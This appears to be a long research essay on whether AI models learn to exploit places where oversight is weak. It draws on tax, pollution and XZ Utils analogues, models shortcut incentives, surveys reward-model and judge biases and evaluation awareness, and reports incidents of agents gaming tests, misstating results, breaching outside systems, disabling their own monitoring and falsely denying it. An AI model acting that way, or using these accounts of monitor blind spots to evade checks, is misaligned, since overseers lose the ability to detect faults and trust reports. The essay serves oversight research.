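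Drivers in the drunk-driving trial learned where the checkpoints were and adapted, even though nobody had published a schedule. In the trial's registry entry, Banerjee et al. (2017) estimate that the best policy would put half of the checks on roads that initially had less drunk driving. When there are too few checks to cover every road, a checkpoint on the worst one leaves the chance of detection on the others at zero, and drivers who know about it can take one of those.

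### Income that nobody else reports

Tax data show uneven scrutiny across a whole country. Employers report wages to the tax authority, so a false figure on a worker's tax return is easy to spot. Much small-business income has no such second source. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates for 2014 to 2016. Taxpayers misreported about 1 percent of income that third parties also reported in substantial detail, and about 55 percent of income with little or no such reporting.

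In Denmark the contrast is even sharper. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports an evasion rate of 0.3 percent for income that third parties report and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reports. Because third parties report 95 percent of all income, the overall rate is about 2 percent. This average mostly reflects Danes' honesty about income the state can already see, so a government that saw only the average might wrongly conclude that they are as honest about the rest.

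People with self-reported income may also differ from employees in other ways, and their accounts are harder to keep. The randomized part of the Danish study addresses these differences. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) followed more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom had been chosen at random for a thorough audit. Audited taxpayers later reported substantially more self-reported income, as did people who received a letter threatening an audit. The letter had a larger effect when it stated a higher audit probability. So people's beliefs about detection change what they report, much as the deterrence condition predicts, and announcing the odds of an audit itself affects reporting.

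The American figures mix deliberate misreporting with error, and GAO notes that the IRS lacks the data to distinguish them. Among people with income from their own business, audits found that 65 percent had reported too little and 7.5 percent too much. Carelessness alone should produce more over-reporting than that, which hints that some of the under-reporting is deliberate, although taxpayers may also forget a cash payment more easily than an expense. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts annual losses from fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* puts the total gap for 2022 at $696 billion, a projection that still draws on audits from 2014 to 2016. The fraud estimate covers some hidden activity that the tax gap may not, but the two figures suggest that well over half of the missing tax is not fraud. Much of that portion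 may resemble the errors that blind selection leaves in a model, which survive because nothing corrects them.

Even full audits detect some kinds of underpayment less well than others. Auditors found $145 billion of the $278 billion a year that the IRS estimates individuals underpaid by understating what they owed, or 52 percent. For people with their own business, auditors found $34 billion of an estimated $80 billion, or 43 percent. The IRS makes these estimates by comparing examiners and calculating what a hypothetical best one would have found, so the estimates leave out any kind of evasion that no examiner can see. In a pilot with very high earners, specialist examiners generally found different problems than the usual examiners did. A developer who estimates its monitors' detection rate by comparing them with one another would likewise miss any blind spot they all share.

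### Patience in a neglected project

In pollution and tax, people took advantage of gaps that already existed. The case of XZ Utils involved a deliberate search for a weakly checked place. XZ Utils is a compression program used in many Linux systems, and in 2024 someone hid a backdoor in it, a secret way into computers running it. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) traces the account responsible back to October 2021. For more than two years, whoever ran it did mostly useful work on the project and gained the trust of the single volunteer who maintained it. Przymus and Durieux think the small team was part of the attraction.

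Freund found the backdoor by investigating oddly slow logins, not by reviewing the code. Logins on some test systems had gone from about 0.3 seconds to 0.8 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Freund announced the discovery before most Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions. Przymus and Durieux call the discovery partly a stroke of luck.

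The five-fault calculation works only if each step contains a fault that a reader could recognize. It implies that someone should have caught the attack early, because the attack took many steps over a long time. But most of those steps were ordinary, helpful contributions, and those that look suspicious now did not at the time. Penalties would hardly have helped either, because the attacker used an invented persona and could abandon it.

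It is a single case, and people know about it only because it failed. Nobody can tell from it how often similar attempts succeed.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The people in these cases had good information about the checks. Polluters had a published calendar, taxpayers know which income their employers report, and drivers passed the checkpoints repeatedly. A model working on a single job usually has no such information and must rely on general knowledge of how people review, though the worked example shows that even a fair guess at the weakest part helps it a lot.

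The larger difference between these cases and an AI model is motive. Polluters save money by running their plants on unmonitored days, and tax evaders keep money they owe. The cases show that agents who have a reason to cheat and know how tend to do it where checking is weak, but they aren't evidence that a model has such a reason.

Copies of one model also share the same dispositions, whereas people vary. Most counties showed little or no gap in air quality, and taxpayers make their decisions separately, so a government can tolerate a moderate amount of cheating. But if one copy of a model would sabotage a certain kind of job, the others probably would too, and the damage could add up across thousands of companies before anyone noticed.

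That similarity also gives overseers an advantage that no tax authority has. GAO reports that the IRS struggles to validate its estimates of missed evasion because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. A developer can give the same model the same job a thousand times, which is enough to see whether its faults appear in different places when the reviewer changes.

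## Could training teach a model where checking is weak?

Blind selection can teach a model to cut corners wherever its reward model rarely detects it. This follows from simple arithmetic and is consistent with a 2024 experiment, in which people approved models' wrong answers more often after the models were trained against imperfect rewards. There is much less evidence that training can teach a model which parts of a long task get little checking. Even if a model did learn to cut corners in those parts, that habit would fall short of sabotage.

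### When does a shortcut pay?

Suppose a model can take a shortcut in each part of a task, such as filling in a settings file without looking up the right values. In part i, the shortcut raises the score by g. The reward model detects it with probability dᵢ and then subtracts p. On average, the shortcut changes the score by

g − dᵢ × p

so training favours it wherever

dᵢ < g/p.

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.25, so training removes the shortcut from parts where the reward model detects it more than a quarter of the time and encourages it in the others.

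This condition is equivalent to the one for deterring a saboteur, with p equal to the lost gain plus the penalty (b + c). Here, however, the model doesn't need to know the odds or dislike the penalty.

Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a shortcut in part i by exp(0.1 × (g − dᵢ × p)), as some standard training rules do in simple cases. The model initially takes the shortcut one time in ten in each of three parts of the billing software.

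| Part | Chance of detection | Average effect on score | Shortcut rate after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice formula | 0.9 | −2.6 | almost 0 |
| Automated tests | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.07% |
| Settings file | 0.1 | +0.6 | 69% |

At the start, the model takes 0.30 shortcuts per job and the reward model detects half of them. After 50 rounds, it takes 0.69 per job and the reward model detects a tenth. Cheating has more than doubled, but detected shortcuts have fallen from 0.15 to 0.07 per job, so a developer who watched only that number would think cheating had halved.

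Raising the penalty to p = 20 lowers the threshold to 0.05, and training then removes the shortcut from the settings file too. But no penalty works where the chance of detection is zero, and false alarms make penalties less effective elsewhere. If honest work in part i triggers the penalty with probability aᵢ, training favours the shortcut wherever dᵢ − aᵢ < g/p. For example, if a reward model detects 30 percent of shortcuts but also penalizes 10 percent of honest work, the difference is only 0.2, so training still favours the shortcut when the threshold is 0.25.

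Training can also reinforce only what the model tries, so a model that never takes a shortcut in the settings file never gets a reward for one.

The derivation's most doubtful assumption is that the model can learn a separate habit for each part. If the model instead has a single tendency to cut corners equally in every part, training responds to the average chance of detection. That average is 0.5 in the example, so training removes the shortcut everywhere, including from the settings file that the reward model hardly checks. If the average were below 0.25, training would encourage shortcuts everywhere, even in the invoice formula. Real models probably fall between these two cases. A more capable model can draw finer distinctions between situations, which would bring it closer to having separate habits.

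### Workers who earn a bonus for only some tasks

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a similar problem with human workers. A worker divides effort between several tasks, but the employer can measure only some of the results. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. For instance, teachers who earn more when test scores rise may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

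The model helps explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. If the unmeasured task is essential and the worker will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, a fixed wage can be the best contract, even if the employer can measure the other task well and a bonus would greatly increase effort on it. The worker gains nothing from favouring either task under a fixed wage, and so is willing to divide the time as the employer asks.

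Applied to AI training, the economic model predicts that an AI may neglect unrewarded work as well as take shortcuts. If the reward depends only on whether code passes its tests, the AI may get worse at documentation simply because documentation isn't rewarded. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be to train less hard on whatever is easy to score. Developers would give up a lot by doing this, because they use automatic checks of final results to train models in maths and coding, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes.

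The comparison fails in one respect that matters for oversight. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker knows which tasks earn a bonus and can adjust as soon as the contract changes, but a model keeps its learned habits after the scoring stops.

### What reward models and AI judges overvalue

A typical reward model is a language model that outputs a single numerical score instead of text. Developers also use AI judges, language models that read two answers and choose the better one. Both react to features that have little to do with quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models trained against AI judges may learn to exploit such biases instead of improving their answers.

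The best-known bias in reward models is a preference for long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models a right and a wrong answer to school maths problems. The right answer was either concise, at 171 words on average, or wordy, at 477. An older reward model chose the right answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones chose it more often when it was concise, and even preferred some short wrong answers to long right ones. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

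Fein and colleagues found other biases in all five reward models. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the right answer began with an admission of uncertainty. Even on questions that a model could answer correctly, it favored a wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time if a user had suggested it, depending on the model. Rewards also varied slightly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. An answer's position in a list of options made a difference of 2 to 28 percent.

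Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers h, for answers with and without a feature such as wordiness. The average difference gives a direction u, scaled to length one, and subtracting the part of h that lies along it removes much of the bias:

h′ = h − (u · h) u

Subtracting the bias from the reward models worked for length, uncertainty and answer order, and barely changed accuracy on a general test. It did not work for agreement with the user, because removing the tendency to accept wrong suggestions also made the models reject right ones. A developer can also subtract only a bias that someone has thought to look for.

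AI judges vary widely in how much they favor an answer because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, so a developer who tested only for consistency would have thought it reliable. Answer length had almost no correlation with any judge's verdicts.

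*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) tested five newer judges and two from 2024. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of the newer judges' verdicts, beyond those that changed when the same question was repeated, compared with 37% and 21% for the older two. The newer judges also marked answers down for padding. But an emotional tone or an invented citation swayed them about as much as it swayed the older ones. Distrusting the invented citations may have been sensible, though, and the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear.

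Cheaper judges still have the same weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. All eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. Often such a feature changed the probability but not the verdict. That would be harmless if the judge only had to pick the better of two answers, but not in training, where the probability could serve as the reward.

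Small biases may matter most late in training. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), answer order has the strongest effect when two answers are close in quality. Once a model has learned most of a task, many of its attempts are about equally good, so irrelevant features could determine which ones training reinforces.

### Does it matter where in an answer the error is?

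These biases concern whole answers, but in *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how scrutiny varies by position within answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made pairs of copies of an answer, with a false or harmful statement inserted in one copy and a harmless counterpart at the same point in the other, and varied that point between pairs. The copy with the harmless statement should get the higher score. Two models from 2024 judged 7,200 such pairs.

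GPT-4o, acting as a judge, did worst when the error was in the middle, and its accuracy generally fell as answers got longer. The other evaluator, a dedicated reward model from the Skywork family, was less affected by length but was better at detecting errors near the end. A model trained on its scores would therefore lose less reward, on average, for an error near the beginning.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to concentrate on the end because the pairs in its training data differed mostly in their later parts. The model's design may also contribute. Reward models of this kind usually compute the score from their internal state at the last token, and the transformer's structure lets recent tokens influence that state directly.

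Checking can also be weaker for an argument's steps than for its conclusion. *BiasScope* (2026) describes judges that check whether the final answer is right but overlook faulty reasoning. The typed decision models did well here. When Lukassen and colleagues added flaws to the reasoning in the better of two answers, the typical model's probability for that answer fell by 0.83. But the flaws may have been obvious, and the answers were much shorter than an agent's log.

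So at least two scorers had uneven profiles within an answer, and the profiles had different shapes. A model could learn to exploit this unevenness in training, but Huang and colleagues measured only how the scorers rated finished answers and did not train a model against either one.

### The wrong answers that people approved

In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how training a model against an imperfect reward affects the people who check the results (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, usually with a reward model that imitates their ratings.

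In one task, the model answered questions about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and reviewers had ten minutes to check each one and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid reviewers more for correct judgments and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

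| Task | Reward in training | Wrong answers approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so less effort on their part doesn't explain the increase.

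The programming task comes closest to the derivation. Each problem had 34 tests on average, but the reward depended only on the two simplest, so errors that appeared only with more complicated inputs did not lower it. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their reviewers also relied on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average. The reward's correlation with the reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between reviewers.

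The reviewers therefore missed the same kinds of errors as the reward did. After training, wrong programs could pass every test that a reviewer wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. A model can learn to exploit its later overseers' weaknesses without access to them if the training reward has the same weaknesses. AI judges may share weaknesses to a similar degree. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and ordinary judges changed their verdicts on largely the same questions.

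Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether the answer was actually correct. These models did become better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. The likely cause of the misleading answers is therefore the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer could read about a fifth of the passage in three minutes, so one who wanted to check an argument against the text mostly had to guess where to look. We can infer little from the numbers about what an unhurried expert would approve today. The researchers also didn't record where in an answer the errors were, so the study shows selection by kind of error but can't show whether there was selection by location.

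### Does cheating in training lead to worse?

Developers call it reward hacking when a model scores highly without doing the task as intended. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this still occurs in recent frontier models. They point out that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as in the derivation. A monitor that works well at the beginning of training may therefore detect almost no cheating by the end, even if the model still cheats.

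Their remedy is to let the model learn from detected cheating, but only in a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also removed cheating that the monitor had missed, probably because detected and undetected cheating are similar enough for the model to learn them together. This is evidence that the model doesn't form completely separate habits for the two, though it comes from small models and simple monitors. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the directions in which training can change a model. In maths tasks, this delayed the point at which the model began exploiting shortcuts.

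Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that reward hacking can also generalize to deception and to sabotage of research. In the sabotage experiment they cite, published in November 2025, Anthropic gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it on real coding tasks. After the model learned to cheat, it also reasoned about malicious goals and sometimes attempted sabotage, although the training rewarded neither.

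Because the researchers had supplied that information in advance, the experiment shows that such generalization can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Learning to cheat was apparently less harmful than learning to be a model that breaks rules.

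Experiments give some support to the worry that blind selection could lead to deliberate sabotage, but none shows the full sequence, from a gap in one place to deliberate harm hidden in the same place.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, warned in Toronto in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*). Christiano's example was a safety evaluation in which a Claude agent tried to hide its actions from a human. Christiano added that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

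Christiano connects this to the risk of a takeover by AI systems that people could no longer stop. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put that risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. His estimate rests on many assumptions about how fast AI will improve and how developers will respond. The claim about grading is narrower, and someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely could still accept it.

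The best reply is that the problem seems to be shrinking. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a December 2026 report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If developers can fix reward hacks about as fast as they appear, gaming the grading is an ordinary engineering problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025), an Anthropic researcher who worries about future models, judged most current ones "pretty well aligned".

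Christiano accepts part of this. According to the summary of the interview with Patel, fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. The disagreement is mainly about later models, which may produce work that no available grader can judge.

The fall in cheating is also hard to interpret. In the billing example, detected shortcuts halved while the true number more than doubled, so fewer detections could mean that models cheat less or that they cheat in places the test doesn't cover. Outside tests help distinguish the two if their checks differ from those used in training. *Reward-Hacking* (2026) reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, now publishes a comparison of how prone models are to reward hacking. A low rate in such a test is much better evidence of honest work than a low rate on the developer's own training checks.

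### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varied how closely a reward model checked different places during training and then measured where the faults ended up. Huang and colleagues varied where errors appeared but didn't train a model against the scorers, while Wen and colleagues trained models without varying how closely different places were checked.

A small model would be enough for the experiment. Researchers could train copies of it to write ten-part reports, using a reward model that detects 95 percent of shortcuts in nine parts and 5 percent in the other. The weakly checked part would differ from copy to copy. For a control group, the reward model would detect 86 percent of shortcuts in every part, which is the same average rate. Afterwards, the researchers would thoroughly check every part of every report.

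If models learn separate habits for separate places, each copy should take shortcuts mainly in its own weakly checked part, and the control group should take almost none. If they learn one general habit, both groups should stop taking shortcuts everywhere, because the average rate of checking is far above any plausible threshold for discouraging them. That would be reassuring, because good checking in most places would then protect the rest. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether this protection weakens as models learn to distinguish more finely between places.

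### Why a misplaced shortcut is not yet sabotage

Unlike a shortcut, sabotage usually doesn't raise the score. If g = 0, the average effect on the score is −dᵢ × p, so training discourages sabotage wherever there is any chance of detection. If planting a fault takes effort the model could have spent on the task, g is negative, and training slightly discourages sabotage even where nobody checks.

Uneven checking alone would therefore not create sabotage. But where overseers cannot detect a fault and it does not lower the model's reward, training neither encourages nor discourages it. A harmful tendency that arose another way, for instance by generalizing from reward hacking, could persist there.

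One result also suggests that the two kinds of fault differ inside the model. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activations, to recognize wrong programs. It worked well on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but did little better than guessing on the models from their own experiment. The probe may have failed for another reason, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a detector built for deliberate sabotage will find the faults that training leaves behind by accident.

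A habit is also less useful to a model than knowledge would be. The model in the billing example is careless with settings files because training once rewarded carelessness there, but it couldn't use that habit to plan where to hide something else. It would first have to notice the habit and work out what that implies about the reward model, much as OpenAI's model sometimes inferred from its own behaviour what training had rewarded. It would then have to judge whether the engineer who now reviews its work overlooks the same files.

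## Do current models notice and use gaps in oversight?

Current models often recognize when they are being tested, and at least one cheats far less when its prompt mentions a test of its behaviour. In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems, worked around restrictions and in two cases weakened the monitoring of their own work, apparently to finish what they had been asked to do. No published case shows a model choosing to do harm where it knew checking was weak, but overseers could easily have missed one, so the lack of such cases is only modestly reassuring.

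### Telling a test from real work

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The model may mention this in its answer or written reasoning, or the recognition may be visible only in its internal activations. This ability gives the model crude information about the scrutiny profile, because developers generally examine tests more closely than ordinary work. A model that can distinguish the two can infer which jobs are likely to have a high d(x), but not which part of a job a reviewer will skip.

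Anthropic's figures for evaluation awareness have risen. In automated audits, 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high for it, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The numbers come from the models' system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, and from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the latest card.

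To produce these scores, an investigator with tools for reading internal activations examines each transcript, and a judge then rates it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. A model that recognized every test but ignored the fact would score low. The rise could mean that newer models recognize more tests, or that they let the recognition affect more of what they do. cheema complains that the card doesn't give the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, so Mythos 5.2 might have been more or less careful than usual in those 43 percent of transcripts.

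Other developers' models show the same trend. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. Some models can also identify the specific test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

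OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) treats evaluation awareness as a problem of external validity, meaning whether results from a fixed set of tests carry over to real use. The company also monitors models during training and internal use, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real traffic is the most useful of these against evaluation awareness, because a model doing a real job would be wrong to conclude that it is being tested, though it can still suspect that it is being monitored.

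### What models do when they recognize a test

Early evidence suggested that models behave better in tests. *The Evaluative Other*, an essay by Gravity7, recounts a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model's reasoning about being in an evaluation reduced its covert actions. If models always behaved better in tests, developers would know which way their results were biased.

The same essay describes a contrary 2026 result from Google DeepMind. When the company's Gemini model recognized a scenario as artificial, its behaviour did not reliably improve. If it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest, it did more unethical things, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's solution.

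Hsu and Arnesen also found worse behaviour in tests. In long tasks where an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, all six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Test results can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice, as well as safer.

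*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment that found the more worrying pattern in one model. The experiment used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating, and added one line to the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Runs with a shortcut, without the line | With the line |
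|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line removed about four-fifths of the newer model's cheating but hardly affected the older model. This seems consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that simply telling an agent about an evaluation changes little, while information about its purpose shifts behaviour, because the added line also reveals what the benchmark measures. The evidence is thin. It concerns one task and took a couple of days to collect, and peralice chose the prompt change that had seemed most telling in earlier work.

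To sabotage a real job, a model would also need to know about its monitor, which is different from knowing about a test. Benchmark.pl's *Badanie* (2026), a Polish news report, describes a study in which some language models followed rules differently after a signal that someone might monitor their answers. A model that responds to such a signal can at least use information about oversight when a prompt supplies it. It is much harder for a model to work out on its own which files a reviewer will skip.

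### A false claim that a reader missed

In the same honeypot work, Fable 5.2 seemed remarkably honest across a larger set of tasks. It cheated in about 10 percent of runs, a third of the next-best model's rate, and hardly cheated at all in most of the tasks. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong.

A closer look showed that the grader was right. The numbers Fable 5.2 gave when describing its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did. Someone who read only the description would have approved the work, as peralice nearly did. Finding the discrepancy required comparing the description with the code.

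This is a real example of a model's false statement getting past a person who read it quickly. It doesn't show that the model put the statement in the description because people trust descriptions, since there was almost nowhere else to put a false claim about a solution. The model was also cheating on a task, not trying to harm anyone. But the billing engineer, who has an hour to review 4,000 lines, would depend heavily on this kind of description.

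### What agents did outside their tests

OpenAI began to publish cases of model misbehaviour systematically in September 2026, when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on the previous six months. In an article on the release, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, Moon (2026) reported that the company doubted the industry could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The public therefore learned of most cases several months after they happened.

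Anthropic's main report on everyday misbehaviour, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers cases in which Claude ran commands on a server when it should not have, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data or got around limits on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

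Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than several from cybersecurity tests earlier in the year. In four of those incidents, an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* lists a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to a public software library and attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 on a real company's website in four separate runs.

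The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident during its own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice then.

The table gives the harm and the delay for five cases where both are at least partly public.

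| Case | Harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German software wiki | About 17,000 posts on a site with some 20 edits in ten years | Outside researchers reported it in September |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare data portal, June | A breach with minor direct effects, according to the prime minister | The government heard of it in September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on a Philadelphia police site, July | A false tip about unsolved murders, which ended up as spam | Detection and reporting took two months |
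| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Unauthorized access to a real outside system | Anthropic found it in August |
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs | AISI reported it on 4 August |

The Medicare details come from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the details of the police tip come from Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

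People rather than models caused at least two of these delays. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The January incident stayed hidden for about seven months because Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, left out a set that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and nothing suggests that the model was involved in it. As in this case, an overseer's own record-keeping can create a place where d(x) is zero.

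### Over-persistence or concealment?

Either over-persistence or concealment could explain these cases. An over-persistent model keeps pursuing its task after it should have stopped, and it will break a rule in its way whether or not anyone is looking. Concealment means acting to keep overseers from learning something, even when doing so doesn't help with the task.

Most of Anthropic's cases look like over-persistence, since Claude usually worked around a restriction when it should have given up. Anthropic blames the summer's cybersecurity incidents on poor operational security and on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. None of this behavior requires a model to have a goal beyond its task. The instructions about a simulation may also have contributed, given how Gemini behaved when it took a scenario for a contest, but the motivated reasoning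 suggests that an honest mistake about the setting doesn't fully explain the incidents.

Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are harder to classify. Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one later falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

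Over-persistence can explain the first step, if the monitoring slowed the work or the instruction was loosely worded. It explains the denial less well, because the denial came afterwards and had no obvious use. But language models misreport their own actions for many reasons. It would help to know how often the same agent misreports actions that nobody would object to. If it does so just as often, the denial is probably an ordinary error, but if it mainly misreports actions that would get it into trouble, concealment becomes much more likely.

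The two explanations can both be true. A model that has learned to pursue a high score may hide a shortcut from the grader as part of doing the task. Fable 5.2's misstated numbers fit this description. In terms of the four conditions, such a model has a motive to hide faults but none to cause harm.

In some examples, the model pursues its own aims. In case studies from summer 2026, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. It separates out cases where a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Anthropic wrote the case studies to illustrate abstract threat models with concrete examples, so they are evidence that agents can behave in these ways but provide little information about how often agents do so in ordinary work.

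### Did any model put harm in a known gap?

Three of the published cases come close to showing a model hide sabotage where its overseers pay least attention, but each falls short in some way. In one, a model learned an approval system's blind spots and used one, but only to finish its assigned task. That gap was also in a control on the model's actions rather than in anyone's review of its work.

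In the monitoring cases, the agents weakened oversight instead of finding a place where it was already weak. This is arguably worse for the overseer, because it lowers d(x) everywhere the monitor covered. It is also easier to discover, because a monitor that stops working leaves a trace, unlike a reader who isn't paying attention.

OpenAI's agents put 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had previously received about 20 edits in a decade. This could suggest that they chose it because it was neglected, but a wiki is also a natural place for agents to post because visitors can edit it. An agent trying to stay unnoticed would be unlikely to make 17,000 edits on such a quiet site. The neglect may explain why nobody intervened, even if it wasn't why the agents chose the site.

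There are public cases of AI agents knowing about gaps in oversight, of agents using them, and of agents causing harm, but no public case combines all three with an intention to do harm. The agents' clumsiness is only weak evidence against skilled sabotage. Clumsy misbehaviour is easier to find, so the public cases would look clumsy even if subtler ones existed.

### The formal assessments

Developers and outside reviewers have tried to assess risk beyond individual cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings to low, though it thought the evidence might still support "very low".

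In METR's October 2026 review of that assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

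These judgments are consistent, because a model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe poses little risk of one, even if nobody can tell what it would like to do. But that conclusion has to be reassessed for each stronger model, and it doesn't cover small sabotage, such as putting one wrong value in the billing software's settings file, which current models can certainly do. Assurance against small sabotage has to come from the models' dispositions or from checks on their work, and METR found those parts of the argument weaker.

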